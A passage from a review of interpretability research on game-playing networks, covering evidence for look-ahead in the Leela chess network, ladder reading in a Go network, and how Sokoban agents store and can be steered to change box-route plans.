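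To look for a second line, Cruz selected puzzles where Leela gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves, one of which began the correct solution. After each first move, Leela also had to give at least 70% to a single reply, and then at least 70% to a single third move. The two first moves and the two third moves had to land on four different squares, so that patching could separate them. Cruz excluded three-move checkmates because Leela seems to process them differently. Of more than 4 million Lichess puzzles, 609 met all the conditions. The published averages cover four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles.

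For puzzles with two good lines, A and B, Cruz altered the board to make both first moves worse, then patched in the resulting activations one square at a time. Patching the square where B's first move lands consistently raised the odds of A's first move. Patching the square of B's third move often did so too, and the same held with the lines swapped. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single good line, and were clearest in the groups where L12H12 is active.

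This counts against the idea that Leela examines only one line and otherwise plays safe. Information tied to the later moves of both lines affects the choice. But this does not show that Leela compares the lines, because the output stage makes the probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose A and B each have 45% and all other moves share 10%. If an intervention lowers only B's raw score by 1, B's probability falls to 23% and A's rises to 63%, although A's raw score has not changed. Disturbing B's third move could raise A's probability in the same way.

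L12H12 fits this simpler account. When both lines match its preferred pattern, the head moves information from B's third move to B's first and from A's third move to A's first, but no significant information between the lines. Lin and colleagues found a similar separation in the newer Leela network BT4. For each of the two most probable moves in a position, they listed the 100 internal features with the most influence on it. On average, the two lists shared about 13 features, or 7.05% of all the features on either list. This overlap was 1.63% when one move was clearly more probable and 8.39% when the two were close. In the positions with a clear favourite, removing a feature had a much larger effect on later features for the same move than on those for the other move.

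Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning, meaning that the network prepares its candidate moves largely separately. It does so partly because its output stage scores each move from its start and end squares. Many of those features describe the present board, so the low overlap is not by itself evidence of several lines of future play.

This counts as search only if each first move's score reflects how its line turns out. If it does, picking the highest score is a rudimentary search two or three moves deep, even if the lines never interact. But the scores may reflect only how well the position matches familiar tactical patterns, in which case the network is comparing two pattern matches without evaluating where either line leads. Both accounts predict Cruz's results, and Cruz acknowledges that the study "cannot definitively determine whether the observed behavior represents true planning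 or sophisticated pattern matching".

An unpublished experiment that Jenner described to Filan comes closer to testing whether the network compares moves. In a few puzzles with two first moves that both start a checkmating sequence, the team watched the value estimate instead of the move probabilities. The estimate stayed high when they disturbed one of the moves but collapsed when they disturbed both, falling by more than the sum of the separate effects. Minimax treats the player's own options the same way, since a position is winning if at least one move wins. The value estimate isn't divided among moves as the probabilities are, so the arithmetic that could explain Cruz's result does not apply. However, the team tried this only briefly, on puzzles they had set up themselves, and did not find a way to collect many more.

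None of the 4 million Lichess puzzles seemed to have two different first moves that both lead to a three-move checkmate of the 112 type, so Cruz composed some that did. In these puzzles, attention head L12H12 linked the third move of one line to the first move of the other. But Leela sometimes chose neither checkmate and may never have been trained on such positions, so these results are weak evidence about its normal play.

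### A test on composed problems

In September 2024, the reader who had argued that Leela recognises multi-move patterns published a test that used the value estimate Leela produces along with each move. If Leela picks the first move of a forced checkmate because it has calculated the checkmate, it should also rate the position as almost certainly won.

The test positions were chess compositions, problems that people invent to be hard and surprising. They look unlike ordinary games, so memorised patterns should be less useful. The test set had 1,895 problems, selected from 193,704 on the website of a German association for chess composition. Each had normal rules and exactly one winning move for White, and 1,274 were forced checkmates for White in fewer than ten turns.

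Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of the problems, but its value estimates did not match:

- In the checkmates it solved, it gave White a winning probability of around 40%, however long the checkmate took.
- In those it failed to solve, the figure was around 30%.
- When White was far behind in material, the average winning probability fell to zero even in problems where Leela had chosen the winning move.

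Leela also solved long checkmates more often than short ones, whereas long ones are harder for people and search programs. The reader concluded that deliberate calculation cannot explain much of Leela's strength, but conceded that look-ahead might occasionally contribute.

The solving rates are poor evidence for this conclusion. As the reader pointed out, short problems probably have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer later moves to be clever with. Long checkmates are also a poor test of a network whose look-ahead fades around the seventh move (White's fourth turn). The value estimates are stronger evidence, because Leela was no more confident about short checkmates than about long ones, even though a checkmate on White's second turn falls on the third move, well within the range that Jenner and Cruz had studied.

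Jenner replied that many of these problems were probably too hard for Leela, which found the first move partly by luck because it looked natural. His team had used the weak comparison network to exclude such cases. The reader had considered the same filter but expected critics to say that it selected positions networks are bad at. The two held similar views on how much look-ahead contributes to Leela's strength. Jenner thought it quite plausible that the contribution is small, and expected most of the network's weights to store knowledge and patterns.

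The result is stronger evidence against search than against look-ahead. A search that reaches a forced checkmate returns a win regardless of the material on the board, and Leela's estimates in these problems do not follow that pattern. Look-ahead does not require establishing that a line wins by force, so Leela could still represent a later move and use it to favour the first one. The test also does not show what happens in positions more like Leela's training games, where disturbing L12H12 did lower the value estimate.

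### Positions unlike the training data

Much of this dispute is about how a network handles unfamiliar positions. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested this by training a transformer with 270 million weights to copy the moves of the search-based engine Stockfish. They removed from the training data every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour.

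The network found the whole solution to 58.8% of ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of puzzles with the excluded kinds of position, so its tactical skill carried over almost intact. It did less well with larger changes to the game. In a tournament of normal chess against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six. It came fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, and last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king.

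Mészáros and colleagues suggest that switching to Chess960 hurts the network more than Stockfish because Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way in both games. On Lichess, where many opponents also depend on familiar openings, the network's ratings in the two games were nearly equal. These results suggest that the network's knowledge is flexible but still tied to the kinds of position it saw in training. The experiments did not examine the network's internal workings, and it plays far below Leela's level, so they can't show whether Leela's look-ahead would still work under the same changes.

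### Ladders in Go

An earlier study, *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023), found a case where apparent look-ahead in a Go network was a shortcut. The network, Leela Zero, is different from the chess-playing Leela but also learned to predict the results of MCTS. It is convolutional, meaning that each layer updates every point of the board from the points around it.

The study concerned ladders, in which one player threatens to capture a group of stones and the other keeps extending it to escape. The moves are forced and run diagonally across the board in a staircase. At the edge, the defender runs out of room and loses the stones. If the defender already has a stone in the path, it is a "ladder breaker" and the group escapes. People read a ladder by following the staircase in their heads, so ladders seem a natural place to look for internal search.

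Du built 50 pairs of positions that differed by one ladder breaker. Adding the breaker lowered the typical probability Leela Zero gave to the move that continues the ladder from 39.7% to 3.4%. Du then ran the network on the board without a breaker and patched in activations from the board with one. Patching channel 118 alone in the first five of the network's 40 layers accounted for 79.9% of the difference in log-probability, enough to lower the probability from 39.7% to about 6%.

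The timing is the main evidence against search. Information in this network can travel at most two points per layer in each direction. In one of Du's examples, information about the breaker needs at least four layers to reach the ladder move, and channel 118 registers the breaker almost as soon as that is possible. This leaves few layers for playing out a long forced sequence. The channel also behaved nearly the same when Du moved a stone so that there was no longer a ladder. It therefore seems to detect a stone in a certain direction, and other parts of the network must recognise the ladder.

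Du found channels whose activity looked like a ladder being played out across the board, but patching showed that they did not affect the decision. Without that check, they would have looked like convincing evidence of internal search. Du concluded that Leela Zero reads ladders with simple heuristics. The network was also worse at judging ladders that began unusually short or long, and Du attributed its difficulty with long ladders to their rarity in training games.

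A simple ladder allows this shortcut because its outcome depends on whether a stone lies along a predictable path. The chess sacrifices are less regular, so we can't infer from the Go result how Leela, the chess network, handles them. But Leela Zero, the Go network, also learned from the results of a search, and it learned a quick test for ladders that usually gives the same answer as searching.

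## When the chess network finds the winning move and plays another

Leela's T82 network fails some puzzles even though the winning move was its top choice partway through the computation. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek first reported this in August 2025 in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, which they expanded and renamed *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* in 2026. They argue that T82 looks ahead in these puzzles much as it does in the ones it solves, but that its last layers favor safe moves and override the result.

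### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues applied T82's output stage to the activations after each layer, not just the last, to see which moves the network would favour if its computation stopped there. This technique, called the logit lens, comes from research on language models.

The lens is easy to use on many language models, because each layer only adds its results to the residual stream. T82 also rescales the stream after every addition. Each half of a layer, attention or feed-forward, computes

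h′ = LayerNorm(2.34 h + f(h))

where h is the list of activations at a square and f(h) is what that half of the layer contributes. LayerNorm gives the list a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then multiplies each number by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. Activations taken from layer 6 have missed the rescaling in layers 7 to 14, so the output stage would receive them in an unfamiliar form.

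To read layer 6, the researchers set f(h) to zero in all later layers but kept the rescaling, so the activations passed through those layers without picking up new information. They also left out the later layers' LayerNorm biases. This changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

Some versions of the lens train a translator for each layer to reproduce the network's final output. The researchers didn't use trained translators because they would tend to hide the disagreements between layers that the study examines. The drawback is that T82's training never required the output stage to decode activations from the middle layers. When a move ranks first at layer 6, that ranking is the lens's reading of the layer's activations, and the network never acted on it.

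The researchers then treated each layer as a chess player that always picks its top move, and ran a tournament in which every pair played 200 openings with both colours.

| Policy read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten points for each point the opponent scores, so the layer 11 player would score roughly one point in 750 games against the full network. Strength hardly changes between layers 5 and 10, and about 60% of the total gain comes in the last three layers. That gain begins at layer 12, which contains L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the target square of the third move to that of the first. This fits the idea that look-ahead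 reaches the move scores at this depth, although other parts of these layers could also be responsible.

The ranking of the moves also changes between layers. In 10,000 positions from computer games, the early layers' rankings typically correlated negatively with the final ranking, and the correlation stayed low until about layer 12. In the GPT-2 language models, the same measure rises almost steadily. T82 therefore reorders its moves very late, so a winning move ranked first in the middle layers can still drop in the final ranking.

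### Forgotten puzzles

A forgotten puzzle is one whose correct first move is the top move at a middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of them in the Lichess database, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. They kept only puzzles in which T82 missed the first move but gave more than 50% probability to each of the solver's later moves after the earlier moves had been played. This excludes puzzles that T82 could not continue correctly after the first move.

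In the researchers' main example, Black's queen can capture on f1 with check. Stockfish finds a forced checkmate after this capture and evaluates every other move as losing. The table tracks the winning capture, another queen capture that loses, and the queen retreat that T82 finally ranks first.

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (wins) | 45.7% | 47.9% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
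| Queen takes h2 (loses) | 23.8% | 31.0% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen to c8 (loses) | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

The winning move ranked first in every layer until the last. The retreat to c8 had almost no support before layer 13, and it leaves Black the equivalent of nearly five pawns behind.

In 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning that the solver's material balance falls below its starting value at some point in the line. T82 replaces the solution with a quiet move in 68.3%. The reversals vary widely in size and in how much they worsen the position. In one puzzle, T82 preferred a pawn move at 36.12% to a queen sacrifice at 35.99%. In another, the probability of a rook sacrifice fell from 88% at layer 10 to 12% in the final output, but the move that replaced it would have kept the game about level.

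### Look-ahead in puzzles that the network fails

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether T82 looks ahead in forgotten puzzles by repeating the patching, ablation and probing experiments that Jenner and colleagues had run on solved puzzles. Patching the target squares of the third and later moves again had an unusually large effect on the correct first move. The researchers counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's target square lowered the correct first move's log-odds further than 95% of the same patches on random squares did. By this standard, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 usable puzzles.

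In the forgotten puzzles, a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The control probe on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so the move may be harder to decode in those positions. T82 still seems to represent the continuation, though somewhat less clearly than when it succeeds.

The link in L12H12 is active too. In the queen puzzle mentioned earlier, cutting this single attention weight lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The same cut lowered the correct move's log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of all these puzzles, it had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 weights together.

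These results concern the final output, where the network already prefers another move to the correct one. They show that information about later moves still supports the correct move, but not that this information made it rank first earlier. To test that, the researchers cut the link and read the policy at layer 13, just before the last layer. They used the 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first at that layer.

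| Attention weights cut | Correct move loses the lead at layer 13 |
|---|---|
| The link in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The strongest other weight in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| The links in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |

The controls sometimes displace the correct move from first place because its lead is often small. The links have a larger effect, which shows that look-ahead produces the lead in a substantial share of these puzzles. The share may be higher still, because information about the third move can also reach the first move's square by other routes.

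### A late preference for safe play

The researchers suspected that the late layers favour safety. T82's representation of safety is unknown, so they borrowed concepts from Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess engine that evaluated positions with human-written formulas. These formulas separately score features such as each king's safety and each side's threats.

For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change a concept on average:

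Δc = Σ π(m) · Δc(m)

π(m) is the layer's probability for move m, and Δc(m) is the change in the concept's score when that move is played. Suppose a layer gives 75% probability to a move that raises the king-safety score by 40 points and 25% to one that lowers it by 20. Its preference for king safety is then 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 20 = 25.

In 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers leaned towards making threats and exposing the opponent's king. The late layers shifted towards protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. The shift happens at about the depth where T82 drops the forgotten solutions, but that alone does not show a causal link.

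Sandmann and colleagues tested the connection by steering. For each concept and layer, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the final policy's preference for the concept. They averaged this direction over ordinary positions and over all 64 squares, then added it to every square:

h′ = h + s · n · v

The vector v is the direction scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the activations at that layer, and s is the strength. A negative s weakens the preference.

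The best setting weakened the preference for reducing the opponent's threats at layer 13, with a strength of −0.5. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share that T82 solved completely rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. To avoid overstating the gain, the researchers chose the strength on one half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other, over 200 random splits. With the strength fixed at −0.5 on the full set, T82 solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that set, which were not used to choose the setting.

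Random directions helped much less. When the researchers used the data to select the concept and layer as well as the strength, they selected one of the four concepts of threats and king safety in every split, and this particular setting in 180 of the 200 splits.

Steering might just make T82 more likely to play captures and checks, whatever the risk. That would often be enough to solve a forgotten puzzle, because 98.3% of the solutions start with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. The researchers measured how well each concept separates such moves from others, and found that the concepts that do this well also tend to steer well. Three of the four safety-related concepts, especially the opponent's threats, still worked better than this relation predicts. A stronger tendency to play forcing moves therefore probably explains only part of the gain.

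In the general puzzle set, steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but also 34.4% of those that T82 had not solved at any layer. With a total of 519 recoveries, these percentages imply that about 450 of T82's roughly 1,140 failures were forgotten puzzles. The more than 200 recoveries among the other failures cannot come from restoring a move that had ranked first at an earlier layer. In some of these puzzles, the solution may have ranked near the top without reaching it. Others may have been recovered because bold moves are right more often in puzzles than in games. If so, the steered network would also be a doubtful choice for ordinary play.

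Steering at an early layer gives better evidence that T82 finds a solution and then suppresses it in a late layer. When the preference for exposing the opponent's king was strengthened at layer 2, the solve rate rose to 92.1%. In the 240 forgotten puzzles this recovered, the correct moves' probabilities stayed close to normal in the middle layers, where they should have risen if the change had made T82 better at finding tactics. About three quarters of the gain in log-odds came in the last layer. The change at layer 2 therefore seems to have worked mainly by weakening the last layer's suppression of the correct move.

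The researchers have not traced how the weights produce this effect. In place of T82's own concepts, they used ones that people designed for another engine, and these measure only what changes after a single move. The steering results therefore support a late bias against risky moves, but they don't show what T82 itself represents as risk.

### What the search would have taught

T82 learned from the visit shares of searches. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether it was correctly copying searches that had also missed the sacrifices. They ran a fresh search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings that had produced T82's training data. On average, the searches put 93.1% of their visits on the correct move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles.

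The training objective would therefore have favoured the solution if these positions had occurred in training, but they most likely never did. The failure comes from how T82 generalises from the positions it did see. In most of those, avoiding a risky sacrifice was presumably a good choice.

The last layer's effect on the training loss looks like a trade-off of this kind. The average cross-entropy to the search's visit shares rises from 1.72 at layer 13 to 2.22 after the last layer on forgotten puzzles, but falls from 1.03 to 0.52 on solved ones. Part of this contrast arises because the researchers sorted the puzzles by whether the final output was correct. But the last layer also adds almost 600 Elo points in the tournament, so it clearly helps in general.

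The search succeeds because it can try the sacrifice and evaluate the position that follows. In forgotten puzzles, T82's value output gives the player an average winning probability of only 21.6% before the solution move, but 75.6% once it is on the board. In the queen puzzle, the estimate jumps from 1.4% to 99.8%. A normal search soon exploits this difference, even though T82's policy gives it a poor start:

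| Search budget (positions) | Solved with the final policy | Solved with the layer 13 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

A search can choose a move with a low prior if the lines it explores from that move turn out well. T82 has no equivalent rule. Its look-ahead adds to a move's score, but other learned preferences also raise or lower that score and can outweigh the look-ahead. A network trained by distillation to copy a search can therefore learn to follow a line of play without learning the search's method of choosing a move by how that line turns out.

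It also means that a wrong move is poor evidence that T82 did not look ahead, and that finding look-ahead inside the network is not enough to predict its move.

### Shallow aggression as a rival explanation

The term "forgotten" implies that T82 had computed the solution. Some middle layers may instead have selected the right move because they favor captures and checks. A later layer that dropped such a move would be discarding one that was right by chance.

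The queen puzzle gives this explanation some support. The winning capture was already the top move at layer 0, which is very unlikely to have calculated a forced checkmate. That layer gave 98% of its probability to the queen's four possible captures, three of which lose. Since nearly all the solutions start with a forcing move, a crude preference for aggressive moves will often pick the correct one. The definition is also loose, because it requires the correct move to rank first at only one of the earlier layers.

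By layer 12, however, the winning capture in the same puzzle has risen from 60.3% to 88.3%, while the capture on h2 has fallen from 23.3% to 3.3%. A general preference for captures would not separate the two moves. Something at this depth distinguishes the sacrifice that works from one that doesn't, and the L12H12 link is a plausible source because cutting it weakens the winning move.

The correct move still leads at layer 13 in only 3,781 of the 8,648 puzzles, or 43.7%. In the rest it had already fallen behind, so the last layer cannot be the whole explanation. Even where look-ahead is present and the correct move still leads, cutting both known links leaves it in the lead in more than half of the cases. Those leads may depend on look-ahead through other routes, or on shallow preferences that happen to be right.

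T82's low value estimates before the sacrifice is played do not settle whether it had established that the sacrifice wins. The value estimate also comes after the last layer, so whatever suppresses the sacrifice there may lower the estimate too.

Each explanation is probably true of some puzzles. The ablations make it hard to dismiss the whole set as lucky guesses, and they identify hundreds of puzzles in which look-ahead had put the correct move ahead before T82 dropped it, but they do not show that all 8,648 were solved by calculation. Cutting the look-ahead links while steering could help separate the cases. If the recovered moves disappeared, steering would be restoring the result of look-ahead, whereas moves that survived might be due more to the added aggression.

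Sandmann and colleagues also applied the logit lens to four other Leela networks, which differ in size and training, and found forgotten puzzles in all of them. The ablation, steering and search experiments used only T82, so the cause could be different in the other four networks.

Lin and colleagues found a similar mistake in the newer network BT4. In the one-move checkmate on h7 described earlier, BT4 gives the winning move 28.8% and a pawn capture on g7 35.8%. They traced this preference to features that give too much weight to defensive concerns around White's pawn on g2. This is a single position, and it involves no look-ahead for the network to overrule. The preferred capture also gives check, so it is not a quiet move. Still, the case suggests that defensive considerations can outweigh an immediate win in another Leela network.

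## How a Sokoban network holds a plan

Leela's look-ahead may come partly from the searches it learned from. The Sokoban networks learned from reward alone, but researchers have found plans in them that cover dozens of steps, and have changed those plans to send boxes along different routes.

### The puzzle

In Sokoban, an agent moves around a walled grid one square at a time and has to get every box onto a target. When it steps into a box, the box moves one square ahead unless a wall or another box blocks it. The agent can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck permanently and a box against a wall can only slide along it. A single push can therefore make a level unsolvable long before this becomes obvious. On boards of unlimited size, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the board.

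Guez and colleagues generated the levels that later studies also use. Each has four boxes, four targets and an 8 × 8 playing area inside a border of wall. There are three sets:

- **Unfiltered** levels come straight from the generator, with 900,000 for training and 100,000 for testing.
- **Medium** levels are ones that a small DRC failed in ten attempts, with its memory wiped at every step. That network could solve about 95% of unfiltered levels.
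- **Hard** levels are 3,332 medium levels that a DRC(3,3) also failed in ten attempts, after training on both easier sets.

"Hard" here means hard for this kind of network, which is not necessarily the same as hard for a person or a search program.

### A memory shaped like the board

DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. Each of the three layers in DRC(3,3) stores 32 numbers, called the cell state, for every square and computes 32 more as its output. To update a square, a layer combines the current picture of the board, the output of the layer below and its own previous output, using only the values at that square and its eight neighbours. The same weights serve every square, so a rule the network learns in one part of the board applies everywhere.

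The update of a single number in the cell state is

c′ = f · c + i · u

where c is the old value and u is a proposed new one between −1 and 1. The "gates" f and i, which lie between 0 and 1, set how much of the old value to keep and how much of the new one to add. If c is 0.8, f is 0.9, i is 0.2 and u is −0.5, the result is 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62. With f close to 1 and i close to 0, a square can hold the same information for many steps.

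The network runs through its three layers three times before each action and feeds the top layer's output back into the bottom layer each time. Those nine updates can carry information up to nine squares. A shortcut also gives every square a summary of the whole board. An output stage then combines all the squares into a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward.

Guez and colleagues gave the agent 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off, and subtracted 0.01 at every step. Later rewards count for less, by a factor of 0.97 per step, so finishing 30 steps from now is worth about 4 points instead of 10. After an action a, training changes the weights in proportion to

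(g − v) · ∇ ln π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability the network assigned to the action, v is its estimate of the reward to come, and g is a measure of the reward that followed. The gradient ∇ ln π(a) is the direction of change in the weights that raises ln π(a) fastest. An action that turns out better than estimated becomes more likely. The estimate v is the only prediction about the future that this procedure requires of the network.

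In 2019 the result was the best on this kind of puzzle. After a billion training steps, the networks solved these shares of the unfiltered test levels:

| Network | Design | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Grid-shaped memory | 99% |
| ResNet | Deep stack of layers, no memory | 96% |
| I2A | Learned model of the game, used to imagine futures | 84% |
| LSTM(3,3) | Memory without a grid shape | 74% |

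I2A's own developers had reported 90%, but they generated new levels throughout training and trained I2A's model of the game in advance. The DRC beat even that figure with no component for simulating the game. The LSTM's weak result suggests that memory alone is not enough, and that the memory's grid shape matters a great deal.

The DRC also performed well on unfamiliar levels. When Guez and colleagues raised the number of boxes from four to seven, its performance fell by only 3.5%, compared with 34% for I2A in an earlier test. A nine-layer version that runs through its layers once per step solved 80% of the hard levels in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94%, but took ten hours. These results, and a gain from extra thinking steps, convinced them that the network plans.

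### The plan as a map of arrows

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3), which solved 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels, and asked in what form it might store a plan. What happens to a square in Sokoban depends on the squares around it, so they guessed that the network would plan square by square. For each square, they defined two facts about the rest of the episode:

- **Agent approach direction** is the direction from which the agent will next enter the square.
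- **Box push direction** is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each label can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after an episode ended.

The diagram shows which way the box is pushed in part of an invented level. The box starts on the leftmost arrow, T is the target, and a dot means "never".

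```
·  ·  ·  T
·  ·  ·  ↑
·  →  →  ↑
·  ·  ·  ·
```

The agent starts to the left of the box and pushes it right twice. It then has to walk around to the square below the box to push it up twice. The arrows show the box's route but not this detour, which appears only in the agent's own directions. Once the box has left a square for good, that square's label changes to "never".

To look for these labels in the network, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on the cell state. A one-square probe sees only the 32 numbers at the square in question, so with five possible answers it has just 160 weights. A larger probe sees a 3 × 3 patch. Baseline probes receive the raw board instead, over the same area. Because the answer for most squares is "never", the researchers scored the probes by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five answers and gives rare answers the same weight as common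 ones. The network scores below are for its second layer:

| What the probe predicts | What it reads | One square | 3 × 3 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | Network | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Agent approach direction | Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | Network | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Box push direction | Raw board | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat because its only input is what currently stands on that square. The 3 × 3 baseline is a fairer comparison, and the network still scores far higher. The network's scores hardly improve with the larger patch, so the information about a square seems to be stored at that square.

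Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". They trained probes that saw a layer's entire cell state to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes but only slightly beat their baseline. The network seems to hold a map instead of a list. With several boxes on the board, such a map may not show which route the agent will follow first.

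The decoded maps usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, although they often contain mistakes. The box routes have fewer mistakes than the agent's path, where mistakes tend to occur on stretches where the agent walks without pushing a box. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network mainly plans the boxes' routes and then fits the agent's movements around them. In a 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues traced such directions to individual channels of the memory, which they call path channels.

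### Making the agent take the longer route

Bush and colleagues tested whether the network uses the map by changing the map. They designed 25 levels in which the agent can take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 25 in which it can push one box along a short or a long route to its target. They reflected and rotated each design to make eight levels, for 200 of each type. When the map is unchanged, the network picks the short option.

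At every step, the researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route, repeating this until the agent or box had started along that route. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Layer altered | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
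|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors from untrained probes worked surprisingly well on the agent's path, though their success varied widely between probes, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points at the last layer. Some disturbances of the short path may drive the agent off it regardless of what they represent in the network. Random vectors almost never worked for boxes at the last layer, which makes the 80.6% for boxes more convincing than the higher 98.8% for the agent.

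Leaving out the "never" vectors made the interventions less successful, and the drop was much larger for the agent's path than for the box's route. Bush and colleagues infer that the network plans the two differently, and that the agent's path depends more on which squares to avoid.

A further experiment shows that the same vectors can improve the network's play. In another 200 levels, a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earns a point but blocks the corridor. Without help or extra time, the network failed all of these levels. When the researchers added the direction for the agent's entry into the corridor, the network could solve levels it had failed, by moving the first box out of the way. Damage to the network is a poor explanation for this improvement, though it could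 explain why an agent takes a needlessly long route.

In this test, adding the agent's entry into the corridor at layer 2 worked very well, while adding a new direction for the box there did no better than a random vector. At layer 3, adding the box's direction worked much better than adding the agent's. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its planned routes at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3, and that layer 3 can still change a box's route but no longer checks for conflicts.

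### Redirecting boxes in hard levels

Levels built around a choice between two routes are an easy test. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) used standard hard levels instead. They trained a DRC(3,3) with 1.29 million weights for two billion steps, and it solved 99.3% of unfiltered test levels and 76.6% of medium ones. They probed all three layers at a square together and left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming.

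The box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, which is longer than the median solution to an unfiltered training level (30 steps). The network therefore often holds the route of a box that the agent will not touch until it has moved others.

The 2024 interventions change the activations as little as possible. If h is the list of activations at a square, p is the probe's vector for the desired direction and α is the score that the researchers want the probe to give, the new activations are

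h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squares of p's entries. Suppose p is (3, 4), so that ‖p‖² is 25, and the present score h · p is 5. To reach a score of 30, the formula adds (30 − 5)/25 = 1 times p. If the score is already above 30, it adds nothing. The researchers also set the scores of the other directions to zero.

The 49.3% success rate for boxes is an average over about 24,000 such changes, covering the three alternative directions for each move. The rate was 82.5% on a more lenient "best-case" measure, which counts a success if at least one of the three alternatives works without jamming the box. For the agent's directions, the best-case rate was only 20.7%.

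Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-case measure because the network seemed to avoid pushes that would jam a box, such as a push against a wall when the rest of the route requires the box to come away from it. This explanation is plausible, but the higher score does little to support it. Three independent attempts with a 49.3% chance each would succeed at least once 87% of the time, so three tries alone could account for the rise to 82.5%.

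The network may resist the intervention because changing the direction on one square leaves the rest of the old route stored in the surrounding squares. The two conflict, and the unaltered part may prevail. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that this could also explain why the network often abandons a plan they have imposed. When they steered a box for four steps in a nearly empty level and then stopped, the network found a shorter route and left the imposed one. The network updates its memory from the current board at every step, so it can revise an altered plan. This may be why Bush and colleagues had to add the "never" vectors throughout an episode to keep the agent on the longer route.

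The agent's directions controlled its path in up to 98.8% of the hand-made levels in one study, but in only 7.1% of cases in the hard levels in the other. Differences between the levels probably explain much of this gap. In the hand-made levels, both paths lead to the same boxes, so the agent can change its path without changing any box's route. In a hard level, the next push largely determines where the agent must go, and a new direction for the agent conflicts with the plan for the boxes. A small experiment in the 2024 paper supports this explanation. With one box beside a target and two equally good paths to it, the agent first took three steps right, then turned back and went left. When the researchers used the agent probe to set a path at the first step, the agent kept to it. They conclude that the box directions take priority and that the agent's directions act as secondary guidance.

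Bush and colleagues used probes to predict how the agent enters a square, while Taufeeque and colleagues used them to predict how it leaves. Bush and colleagues tried both with one-square probes and found the entry direction moderately easier to decode, so the 2024 study may have altered a less natural form of the agent's plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues could also read which box the agent would push next, with an F1 score of 74.2 out of 100, and which target it would fill next, with a score of 54.3. Changing these predictions altered behaviour as intended in only about 5% of cases. In hard levels, the boxes' routes were the only part of the plan they could control reliably. They found no comparable way to control the order in which the agent deals with the boxes.

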